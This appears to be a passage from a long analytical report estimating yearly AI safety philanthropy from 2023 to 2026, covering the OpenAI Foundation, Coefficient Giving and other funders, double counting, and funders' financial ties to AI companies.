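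The scope of "AI resilience" has already changed. Taylor's March list had three areas and didn't include cybersecurity. Zaremba treats AI's economic effects as part of the resilience agenda but funds them through a separate programme. If the Foundation merged the two budgets, its "AI resilience" total would jump without any new money for safety.

When Zaremba wrote, the Foundation was still finalising the $130 million and had not published a list of grantees or a split among the four areas. The clearest example so far is a grant of $17.2 million to the detection division of SecureBio, the nonprofit that built the Virology Capabilities Test with money from the AI Safety Fund. SecureBio sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect a new virus that isn't on any list of known threats. It plans to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three,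 take nasal swabs in three more cities and have people try to evade the system to find its gaps.

If this grant is part of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13% of it. The rest could be divided in many ways, and the amount that counts as AI safety money depends heavily on the division:

| Assumed split | All four areas | Without young people | Model safety only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quarters | $130 million | $97.5 million | $32.5 million |
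| Half to biosecurity, a sixth to each of the others | $130 million | $108 million | $22 million |
| Half to young people, a sixth to each of the others | $130 million | $65 million | $22 million |
| Half to model safety, a sixth to each of the others | $130 million | $108 million | $65 million |

The last row looks optimistic for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for a "founding grantmaker" to run the model safety programme, from finding projects to paying grants. The copy on data.org gives an application deadline of 30 September 2026. Zaremba's team could have made large model safety grants before filling the post, but it has probably not spent $65 million while still looking for the programme's first grantmaker.

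The money for young people is easy to exclude, because research on whether chatbots harm children's friendships may be valuable but isn't about catastrophic AI risk. Biosecurity is harder to classify, because SecureBio's system would detect both AI-designed pathogens and natural ones. Coefficient Giving has supported the same work, but it runs biosecurity as a separate fund from AI, so its AI safety total for 2025 presumably excludes that support. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's grant but not Coefficient Giving's would make the Foundation look larger than it is.

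Model safety alone is the best match for older estimates. Any biosecurity or cybersecurity grants that respond mainly to AI should appear beside it as a separate figure. If the split was equal, approved model safety grants total $32.5 million. If the Foundation had also paid 30% to 50% of its approved grants by December, and had paid model safety grants at the same rate, it would have disbursed about $10 million to $16 million for model safety. Both estimates rest on a guess about the split, and a published grant list could easily change them by a factor of two or more.

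### Why the 5% rule doesn't apply

The Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity but not a private foundation, as the New York Times has reported. Its tax returns are consistent with this, because it files the general return for exempt organisations rather than the form required of private foundations. The 5% payout rule for private foundations therefore doesn't apply to it.

If the rule did apply, 5% of $167 billion would be $8.35 billion a year:

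| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 5% payout | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Paid in those months, if $300 million to $500 million | $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Granted in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |

The comparison with 2025 is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of the year, and a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay what it owed for 2025. The comparison with 2026 is fairer. Even if the Foundation keeps approving $1 billion every eight months, its yearly rate of $1.5 billion would be less than a fifth of a 5% payout.

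The Foundation has reasons not to rush its giving. It had almost no staff when it became rich, and grantmakers who had to spend $8 billion in their first year would probably waste a lot of it. Raising that much would mean selling about 6% of the Foundation's shares every year, or about 1.5% of the whole company. The sales wouldn't weaken its control, which depends on its special voting rights, but they would leave it with less to give later if the shares kept rising. But waiting is a large risk for a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, and the company was behind its own targets. A 15% fall in the value of the Foundation's shares would cost it $21 billion, most of what it has committed to give away.

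The exemption from private foundation rules also matters for control. A private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so one with a 26% stake would eventually have to sell some of it.

The Foundation could lose its public charity status. Charities that aren't schools, hospitals or churches usually have to show that enough of their income over five years comes from the public. Large dividends from OpenAI could make that harder, although gains from selling shares don't count against a charity.

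### Does the company decide where the money goes?

The OpenAI Foundation is the legal parent of the for-profit company and appoints its directors. A Slashdot commenter who thought the company was the parent and controlled the Foundation called the Foundation a "circular non profit" with "entirely theoretical money." The money is less theoretical than it was, now that grantees have received several hundred million dollars. But the word "circular" is fair, because the Foundation's directors have mostly appointed themselves to the company's board.

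On paper, the Foundation passes three of the five tests: a charity holds the money, the recipients are outside organisations, and the Foundation gets little back from them. Faster detection of viruses in wastewater, for example, does not help sell ChatGPT. The Foundation clearly fails the test on the source of its money, because no other large funder in the field depends so completely on one AI company.

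The choice of recipients is the test people can reasonably disagree on. Programme staff investigate possible grants and make recommendations to the board, which has the final say. Taylor named five senior staff in March. Three had worked at OpenAI: Zaremba, the operations director Jeff Arnold, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice-president who leads work with civil society. The finance chief, Robert Kaiden, came from Deloitte and Twitter. Jacob Trefethen, who runs life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

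The SecureBio grant shows how the two organisations can overlap. SecureBio began talks in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who was then working on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit later introduced SecureBio to Zaremba. Both men then moved to the Foundation, where the talks continued until it made the grant, so it is hard to say exactly when the idea passed from the company to the Foundation. This is not improper, and people who have worked on a problem inside an AI company may be good at spotting useful outside projects.

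Critics also make the simpler argument that the Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion, more than it approved in grants in eight months. If an outside evaluator asked it to fund a study likely to show that OpenAI's newest model is dangerous, even a director who cared only about charity would know that the study could reduce the money available for Alzheimer's research. A stricter conflict-of-interest policy couldn't remove this problem, because the Foundation itself holds the shares. The problem would shrink only if the Foundation sold some of them.

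The grants may help the company even if they produce nothing it can use. OpenAI can point to them when politicians ask what it is doing about the risks of AI, and it might then face less pressure to take more expensive precautions. The programmes carry the company's name, and OpenAI published Taylor's update on both its own website and the Foundation's.

The Foundation presents itself as a charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits everyone. This mission is weak evidence of independence, because Delaware required the company to have the same one. Having its own staff is better evidence. The nonprofit had one employee in 2024, but by 2026 it had specialists in several fields and was advertising more jobs. The Foundation acknowledges on its recruitment page that much of the organisation is still to be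 built.

The terms of its grants are the best evidence that the Foundation acts as a philanthropy. Groups in the 2026 community fund can use any company's AI tools, or none. SecureBio, which also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risks, can spend its grant only on outbreak detection and can publish whatever it likes about any model. Its evaluation team has separate leaders and a separate budget. A company trying to buy a friendlier evaluation would probably not have agreed to these terms. Even so, SecureBio might hope for another grant, and no contract can prevent that from affecting its judgement.

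The Foundation's AI Resources team will arrange access to AI systems for grantees, which could again make it harder to separate the Foundation from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes a "portfolio of access arrangements". If the Foundation pays OpenAI for that access, part of a grant will return to the company as revenue. If OpenAI provides it for free, the access belongs with the other credits, outside the cash total. Access to a competitor's models would raise neither problem.

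On balance, the Foundation's AI safety grants from 2026 belong in the middle count, but the Superalignment grants of 2024 stay in the broad one. The Foundation is a separate legal body, its board makes the final decision on grants, and most board members aren't in the company's management. It only just qualifies, though, because nearly all the people who choose the grants are also directors of the company. Any total that includes the Foundation should therefore appear alongside the total without it. The lower figure is the better estimate of how much money is available for scrutinising OpenAI, at least until the Foundation has funded research that reflects badly on the company.

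## How much do the new funders change the yearly total?

Four rules keep a yearly total of AI safety philanthropy consistent:

1. Each grant belongs to a single year, even if the recipient will spend it over several.
2. That is the year when the funder paid the money, if the date is public. Otherwise it is the year when the funder approved the grant.
3. Only work on catastrophic AI risk counts.
4. Each dollar appears once, where the last private funder in the chain pays it out.

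The first rule makes the yearly totals uneven. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The full amount counts toward 2021, although it averages $2.2 million a year. Spreading such grants out would be more accurate, but funders seldom publish their payment schedules.

The second rule is also hard to follow for 2026. Most funders haven't yet reported what they paid. As a result, many of the figures are plans or forecasts.

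### The total for 2023

An overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, is the most useful starting point. It used the main funders' public grant records and counted only work on risks from advanced AI.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million |
| Total | $80.3 million |

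The LTFF figure is an estimate. The fund gave away $6.67 million in 2023, and about two-thirds of its grants related to AI safety. It received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The overview removed such transfers from its chart of yearly totals, but if the $46 million still includes this one, the correct total is about $77 million.

The overview lists the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants separately, at $10 million each. Adding both announced amounts would raise the 2023 total by 25%, to about $100 million. Counting only what the programmes paid out that year would barely change it, because OpenAI announced the Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 and the AI Safety Fund didn't begin its first round until April 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit made $2.6 million in cash grants in 2023, which would have added only 3% even if all of it had gone to safety.

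Adding everything in the overview gives a much larger total, about $145 million. Besides the two new programmes, the overview lists $32 million for AI companies' own safety teams, $11 million for academic research, and about $1 million each from individual donors and from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity. Most of the extra $65 million is in-house spending, government money or promised funding that had not yet been paid.

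### Coefficient Giving's growth

According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

The jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 may partly reflect a change in definition. The 2023 figure is an outsider's count of grants in a database, while the 2024 figure is the funder's own total for a group of programmes. The two totals may include different kinds of security or training grants.

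Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, which is $58 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million. Manifund's figure could be higher because Manifund added up the public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient Giving doesn't mention AI policy when describing its total, so the $351 million could also be too low. Coefficient Giving's own figure is the safer choice because it covers grants that are not public.

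The 2026 figure depends on a few very large grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The largest AI safety grant it has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Some of these grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that misbehave, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together, the two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total under the first rule. Spread evenly over their terms, they would add about $58 million a year for the first two years.

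Coefficient Giving's own total may also be too low. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, "plus more" from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. The later forecast of over $1 billion may or may not include those donors. Their gifts could also appear in another organisation's total, so $1 billion is a reasonable entry until Coefficient Giving publishes a breakdown.

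### Can anyone double Longview's half-year?

Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, which suggests roughly $30 million or less in 2024. For 2026, Manifund used the running total of AI grants on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that $177 million increase gives $354 million for the year.

The starting figure of $89 million looks too low. If Longview directed about $60 million in 2025 and close to $30 million in 2024, almost nothing is left for 2018 to 2023. The $60 million may include some of Longview's work on nuclear weapons, or the website may have been out of date at the end of 2025. If the website was out of date, some of the apparent growth in early 2026 happened earlier.

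Doubling also assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first, which is risky when a few donors can move the total so much. The same method applied to Coefficient Giving's August would predict $4.2 billion in a year. A few other assumptions give quite different results for Longview:

| Assumption | Longview's 2026 total |
| --- | --- |
| The second half matches the first | $354 million |
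| The same, but the true total at the end of 2025 was $120 million | $292 million |
| The second half returns to the 2025 pace of $30 million per half-year | $207 million |

The midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates is about $280 million. This is still a guess, but it is less likely to be far too high than Manifund's figure of $350 million.

"Directed" is also a loose measure, since it includes grants that clients made on Longview's advice. One fund has a stricter measure. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Those payments are probably a little under a quarter of everything Longview directed over the period. Counting only the fund would leave out most of the money, so the larger figure is better, as long as the clients aren't also counted elsewhere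 in the total.

### The other established funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives $34.92 million as the total expected to go out in connection with its 2025 round. Only $6.74 million of this had already reached recipients, through faster grants made before the round ended. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. If nobody had met the conditions, the round would have paid out $25.2 million.

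Some of the recipients don't work mainly on AI. SecureDNA and SecureBio, which work on biosecurity, were to receive $1.5 million and $754,000. The biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was to receive $667,000, and the Vitalism Charity Project $220,000. Removing these four leaves about $32 million if donors claim every match, or $22 million if they claim none. The higher figure is more comparable with the other funders' commitments.

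SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. No separate AI safety figure is available for 2024, but SFF has typically given $30 million to $40 million a year recently. The midpoint of that range, $35 million, is a rough substitute.

Manifund lists $30 million for Macroscopic in 2025 and $100 million for 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a job advertisement and is the most Macroscopic planned to give. Macroscopic also supports animal welfare and work on reasoning and democracy, so its AI safety total may be lower.

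The smaller funders are harder to measure. The LTFF planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024, probably including over $5 million on AI safety, but it has published no grant reports since early that year. JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It had raised $30 million in three years but hasn't reported its spending, so Manifund estimates that from the average raised, $10 million a year. Manifund gave $6 million in 2025 and about $3 million in the first half of 2026.

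### Money that can appear twice

Tallinn and Schmidt both paid into the AI Safety Fund, which can create double counting. Suppose that the fund had exactly $10 million, that the four AI companies supplied $1 million each, and that the other four donors split the remaining $6 million equally. Each of those four would have supplied 15% of every grant:

| Source | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 | Counts |
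| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four AI companies | $1.60 million | $2.08 million | Broad |
| Schmidt | $0.60 million | $0.78 million | Middle and broad |
| Tallinn | $0.60 million | $0.78 million | All three |
| McGovern and Packard foundations | $1.20 million | $1.56 million | All three |
| Total | $4.00 million | $5.20 million | |

A figure for all of Tallinn's giving would include the $1.5 million he gave to the AI Safety Fund, so anyone using that figure would need to subtract this amount before adding the fund's grants. But the SFF figure for 2025 covers only one round of grants, and SFF doesn't name the AI Safety Fund among the recipients, so there is nothing to subtract. The same is probably true of Schmidt Sciences' own safety programme, since its announced awards went directly to research projects.

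OpenAI's nonprofit made about $6.3 million in safety grants in 2024, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund. Adding the fund's first round of $4 million would give $10.3 million, but that counts the $1 million twice. The nonprofit's other grants should be entered as $5.3 million, which makes the total that reached researchers through the two organisations $9.3 million.

The National Science Foundation's programme combined public money with money from Open Philanthropy, which supplied $5 million of the $20 million for 2023 and 2024. If Open Philanthropy paid half of its share each year and included the 2023 payment in its $46 million for that year, adding the programme's full $10 million a year would give $56 million. That would count $2.5 million twice, so the correct sum would be $53.5 million. The programme's other $7.5 million is government money, which none of the counts includes,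 so leaving it out would bring the total back to Open Philanthropy's $46 million.

The last funder in the chain here is a government agency, so it is easier to record the private dollars under the donor. The total is the same either way, as long as those dollars are counted only once.

The Alignment Project has the same problem, and less is known about its funding. OpenAI's money and Amazon's computing credits account for up to £10.6 million of its £27 million. The other backers' shares of the remaining £16.4 million are mostly unknown.

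If a quarter of the £16.4 million was charitable, that would be £4.1 million, or about $5.5 million. But some of that could already be in the totals for Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both back the Alignment Project. OpenAI's contribution of about $7.5 million is the only one with a known size and a clear category, and it belongs in the broad count. The Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects in 2026, so the money is provisionally assigned to that year.

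A few overlaps among the established funders remain:

- **Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact:** The table below has no separate entry for BlueDot, because Coefficient Giving's total may already include the money behind its grants.
- **The Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund:** The fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The overlap can't exceed the roughly $6 million a year that Manifund gives.
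- **Moskovitz and SFF:** Moskovitz funded a little under half of SFF's main round in 2026 and also supports Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes those gifts, as much as $35 million could appear twice.

Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* describes a $15.2 million grant for Longview's running costs. That money paid for staff and services, while the grants Longview directed came from its clients, so the two sums don't overlap. Money spent on choosing grants is still a cost of the field, even though researchers can't apply for it.

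### The three counts from 2023 to 2026

The table is in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest million. "Unknown" means no usable figure exists, and the totals exclude those entries. A zero means there is no sign of any payment. The figures for 2026 are mostly forecasts.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 46 | 168 | 351 | 1,000 | 2023: January 2025 overview; later years: Coefficient Giving |
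| SFF | 30 | 35 | 32 | 30 | 2023: overview; 2025: Survival and Flourishing Fund, adjusted; other years: Manifund |
| Longview's clients and funds | Unknown | 30 | 60 | 280 | Manifund, adjusted for 2024 and 2026 |
| Macroscopic | Unknown | Unknown | 30 | 100 | Manifund |
| LTFF | 4 | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Overview |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund | Unknown | Unknown | 16 | 16 | Manifund |
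| Astralis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 100 | Manifund |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Manifund |
| AI Safety Fund: Tallinn, McGovern and Packard | 0 | 2 | 2 | Unknown | Frontier Model Forum, with assumed shares |
| **Narrow count** | **80** | **240** | **491** | **1,546** | |
| Schmidt Sciences, including its AI Safety Fund share | 0 | 1 | 16 | 15 | Schmidt Sciences and Frontier Model Forum, midpoints and assumed shares |
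| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | Under 1 | 33 | 2025: Kindora and the foundation's grant total; 2026: Zaremba, with an assumed split |
| **Middle count** | **80** | **241** | **507** | **1,594** | |
| AI Safety Fund: four companies | 0 | 2 | 2 | Unknown | Frontier Model Forum, with assumed shares |
| OpenAI's other grants | 0 | 5 | Unknown | 8 | 2024: nonprofit's tax return; 2026: AI Security Institute |
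| Other AI companies' external grants | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | |
| **Broad count** | **80** | **248** | **509** | **1,602** | |

If Eric Schmidt paid for most of the Superalignment grants, up to $5 million of the 2024 entry for "OpenAI's other grants" would move to the middle count, but the broad total would stay the same.

The narrow count rises nineteenfold in three years, but this overstates the growth because several funders have no figure for 2023. Coefficient Giving and SFF have figures for every year, and their combined giving rises from $76 million to $1.03 billion, almost fourteenfold. That is still much faster than earlier growth. The January 2025 overview found that the yearly funding in its chart had grown by an average of only about $13 million a year since 2014.

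The table omits some donors with no evident tie to an AI company. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies and received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021. If it gave away 10% of $500 million every year, the narrow count would rise by $50 million a year, which is more than all the known money from industry-linked newcomers in 2024 and 2025 combined. The table also omits most individual donors.

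The broad count has proportionally larger gaps. Nobody has published a total for Anthropic's, Microsoft's or Google's grants to outside safety researchers. If these grants came to $20 million in 2025, industry-linked money would be about twice what the table shows, but the broad count would rise by only 4%.

### The newcomers' share

Industry-linked newcomers are absent from the narrow count by definition. Their share of the other two is small in every year:

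| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 0% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Broad | 0% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The industry-linked newcomers' contribution to the broad count grew from $8 million in 2024 to $18 million in 2025 and $56 million in 2026. Their share hardly changed because Coefficient Giving's grants grew almost as fast. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is about twice what the table records for all the industry-linked newcomers over the four years.

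New funders without an industry tie may now matter more. Astralis expected to give $100 million in 2026, nearly twice the industry-linked total.

With a 3% share, the industry-linked newcomers add little to the field's total funding. They can still be important to particular researchers. For example, Schmidt Sciences pays for academic research, and a university team with few other possible funders might depend on it.

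### How much might the OpenAI Foundation have added in 2026?

The OpenAI Foundation could change this picture, because the $33 million in the table is only one reading of its grants. It assumes that a quarter of the $130 million for AI resilience went to model safety. Other readings are possible:

| Reading | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Model safety money already paid, assuming an equal split | $10 million to $16 million |
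| Model safety grants approved, assuming an equal split | $33 million |
| All AI resilience grants in the $130 million | $130 million |
| Manifund's forecast for the whole year | $250 million |

For comparison with the other funders, $33 million is better than $10 million to $16 million because Coefficient Giving's figures are also commitments.

Manifund's $250 million figure is probably too high as a measure of AI safety funding. It combines the $130 million already announced with a guess about later grants, and it includes all four areas of AI resilience, not only model safety.

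The number of grantmakers also limits how much a funder can give. Coefficient Giving predicted in a recruitment post that a single new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore give $33 million with a very small team, but giving $250 million would be much harder unless it made a few enormous grants.

The plausible readings fall between $10 million and $250 million. With everything else in the table unchanged, the industry-linked newcomers would make up 1.6% of the middle count at the bottom of that range and 14.6% at the top. For the broad count, the shares would be 2.1% and 15%.

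The top of the range also includes the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity grants. For a fairer comparison, the narrow count would also have to include the at least $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026. Adding it would reduce the newcomers' highest share of the middle count from 14.6% to 13.5%.

### Which choice moves the total most?

The 2026 total depends more on when Coefficient Giving's grants are counted than on how the new funders are classified. If it paid every grant in two equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of approval, its 2026 payments would be half of the $1 billion approved in 2026 and half of the $351 million approved in 2025, or about $676 million. With three instalments, they would be about $506 million. Real grants vary in length, but either assumption lowers the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

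| Choice for 2026 | Difference in the total |
| --- | --- |
| Count Coefficient Giving's grants when it approves them, or as it pays them | $324 million to $494 million |
| Use the highest or lowest reading of the OpenAI Foundation's grants | $240 million |
| Assume that Longview's second half matches its first, or returns to the 2025 pace | $147 million |
| Use the middle count instead of the narrow one | $48 million |
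| Use the broad count instead of the middle one | $8 million |

Among the choices about new funders, how much of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme to count as AI safety affects the yearly total by far the most. Whether to include AI companies' external grants affects it the least, judging by the grants with known amounts.

In 2023, the total was only about $80 million, so the $20 million that OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum announced that year would have raised it by a quarter. The same sum would add a little over 1% to the narrow count for 2026.

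## How closely are old and new funders tied to AI companies?

The narrow count includes Tallinn and Moskovitz but leaves out Schmidt, although all three invested in Anthropic in the same funding round. Anthropic announced the $124 million round in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) took part.

Coefficient Giving, SFF and Macroscopic account for $413 million of the $491 million in the narrow count for 2025, or 84%. So most of the money in a count meant to exclude the industry came from funders linked to an investment in Anthropic. Anthropic shares didn't necessarily pay for the grants, since Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook. But older funders may still have a stake in AI companies.

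### What the investors did with their shares

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up the chance to profit personally from their stake in Anthropic. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that they moved the $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, they did so in 2025 and haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds it. If the nonprofit still has the shares, they are probably worth well over $1 billion, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026 alone. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, but what the nonprofit can eventually fund will still depend on the price it gets for the shares.

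Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He argues that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. The size of his remaining stake isn't public.

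Macroscopic invested as a nonprofit, so any gains already belong to a grantmaker. Anthropic named it and Tallinn again among the investors in its next round, which Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists both rounds as "past investments", which doesn't make clear whether Macroscopic has sold its shares. Gains on Anthropic could explain how Macroscopic can afford to give as much as $100 million in 2026 after about $30 million in 2025, but it hasn't published figures that would confirm this.

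FTX's own stake did not end up funding AI safety. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake cost $500 million and sold for $884 million after the bankruptcy, and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Conflict-of-interest policies help with some of this. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships. It defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their work for the organisation. That definition suits a grant investigator whose partner works at Anthropic, but it is less useful for a main donor's investments, which could affect the choice of programmes even if no investigator has a conflict.

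### Four kinds of tie

A funder can be tied to an AI company by receiving income from it, owning assets whose value depends on it, or sharing directors or staff with it. People may also have moved between the two, which the table below calls past employment.

One person's career can create several of these ties. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.)

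A dash in the table means the sources named so far report no such tie, though one may exist. The table leaves out AI companies' own grant programmes.

| Funder | Income from an AI company | Assets that depend on one | Shared directors or staff | Past employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | — | Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake, now in a nonprofit; any Meta shares they still own | — | Karnofsky now works at Anthropic |
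| Tallinn and SFF | — | Tallinn's Anthropic investment | — | — |
| Macroscopic | — | Its own Anthropic investment, unless sold | — | — |
| Longview | — | Clients' holdings not public | — | — |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the LTFF) | — | Future donors may hold AI shares | — | — |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund | — | Donors' holdings not public | — | — |
| Lightcone Commons | — | Tallinn's and Moskovitz's, as above | — | — |
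| Astralis | Refuses it | Donors' holdings not public | — | — |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | Beckers's holdings not public | — | — |
| Schmidt Sciences | — | Schmidt's reported Anthropic stake | OpenAI staff reportedly on an advisory board | Schmidt ran Google |
| OpenAI Foundation | Possibly, since the source of its 2026 cash is not public | About 26% of OpenAI | Nearly all its directors | Three of five senior staff named in March 2026 |
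| AI Safety Fund | Four companies | — | Companies appoint the Forum's board | — |
| Alignment Project | Four companies | — | Zico Kolter, an adviser and OpenAI Foundation director | — |

Meta is in the first row because it now develops frontier models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. It was a social network when Moskovitz made his fortune there. The amount of that fortune still in Meta shares isn't public, but it could easily matter more than the Anthropic stake.

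Old and new funders look most alike in the assets column and differ more in who has power over the grants. Tallinn may own Anthropic shares, but Anthropic's managers can't appoint SFF's recommenders, whereas AI companies appoint the board that now oversees the AI Safety Fund. A single score would hide this difference. It would also have to treat a stake that is a small part of someone's fortune the same as one that is nearly all of a foundation's wealth.

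### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

A much larger group of donors with AI shares may soon arrive. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. The company raised $81.3 billion for its business, but the listing matters for philanthropy because founders and employees will be able to sell or give away their shares.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges were worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The lower figure in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) is based on an earlier private price. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled the timing or the recipients.

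Giving their shares away wouldn't end the founders' tie to Anthropic. They jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and each founder can give away 98% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing and still keep a say over it. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share.

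Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It may add more if the share price rises far enough. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so any safety grants it makes would belong in the broad count.

None of this is cash yet. Most employees can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders have to wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. Many gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

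Most of it isn't promised to AI safety either. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $200 million for AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for Bay Area charities. It gave another $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending and doesn't belong in any of the three counts.

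The employees' money could also make the counts less clear. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely main channel for the new giving. If an Anthropic engineer gives through Coefficient Giving, the money will appear in the narrow count unless Coefficient Giving reports it separately.

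Recipients differ in their policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. These policies will matter more as the employees get richer, because Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do these reviews.

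### How much might reach AI safety?

In the best-known estimate, from May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, found that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion meant for philanthropy. If the donors spend 10% of that each year, they would give about $37 billion a year across all causes, according to the technology news site TNW.

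The asset figure is still fairly accurate. At Anthropic's listing price, the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion, and the employees' pledges, including the company's match, are worth about $66 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion at the end of 2025 brings the total to $345 billion.

The 10% is more doubtful. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calls it "not a crazy assumption" but stresses that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. That is probably too low, because Reich's rate seems to describe rich people's giving in general, while Ransohoff's pool is money already set aside for charity.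 Reich also thinks that donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or two may feel they have to spend quickly.

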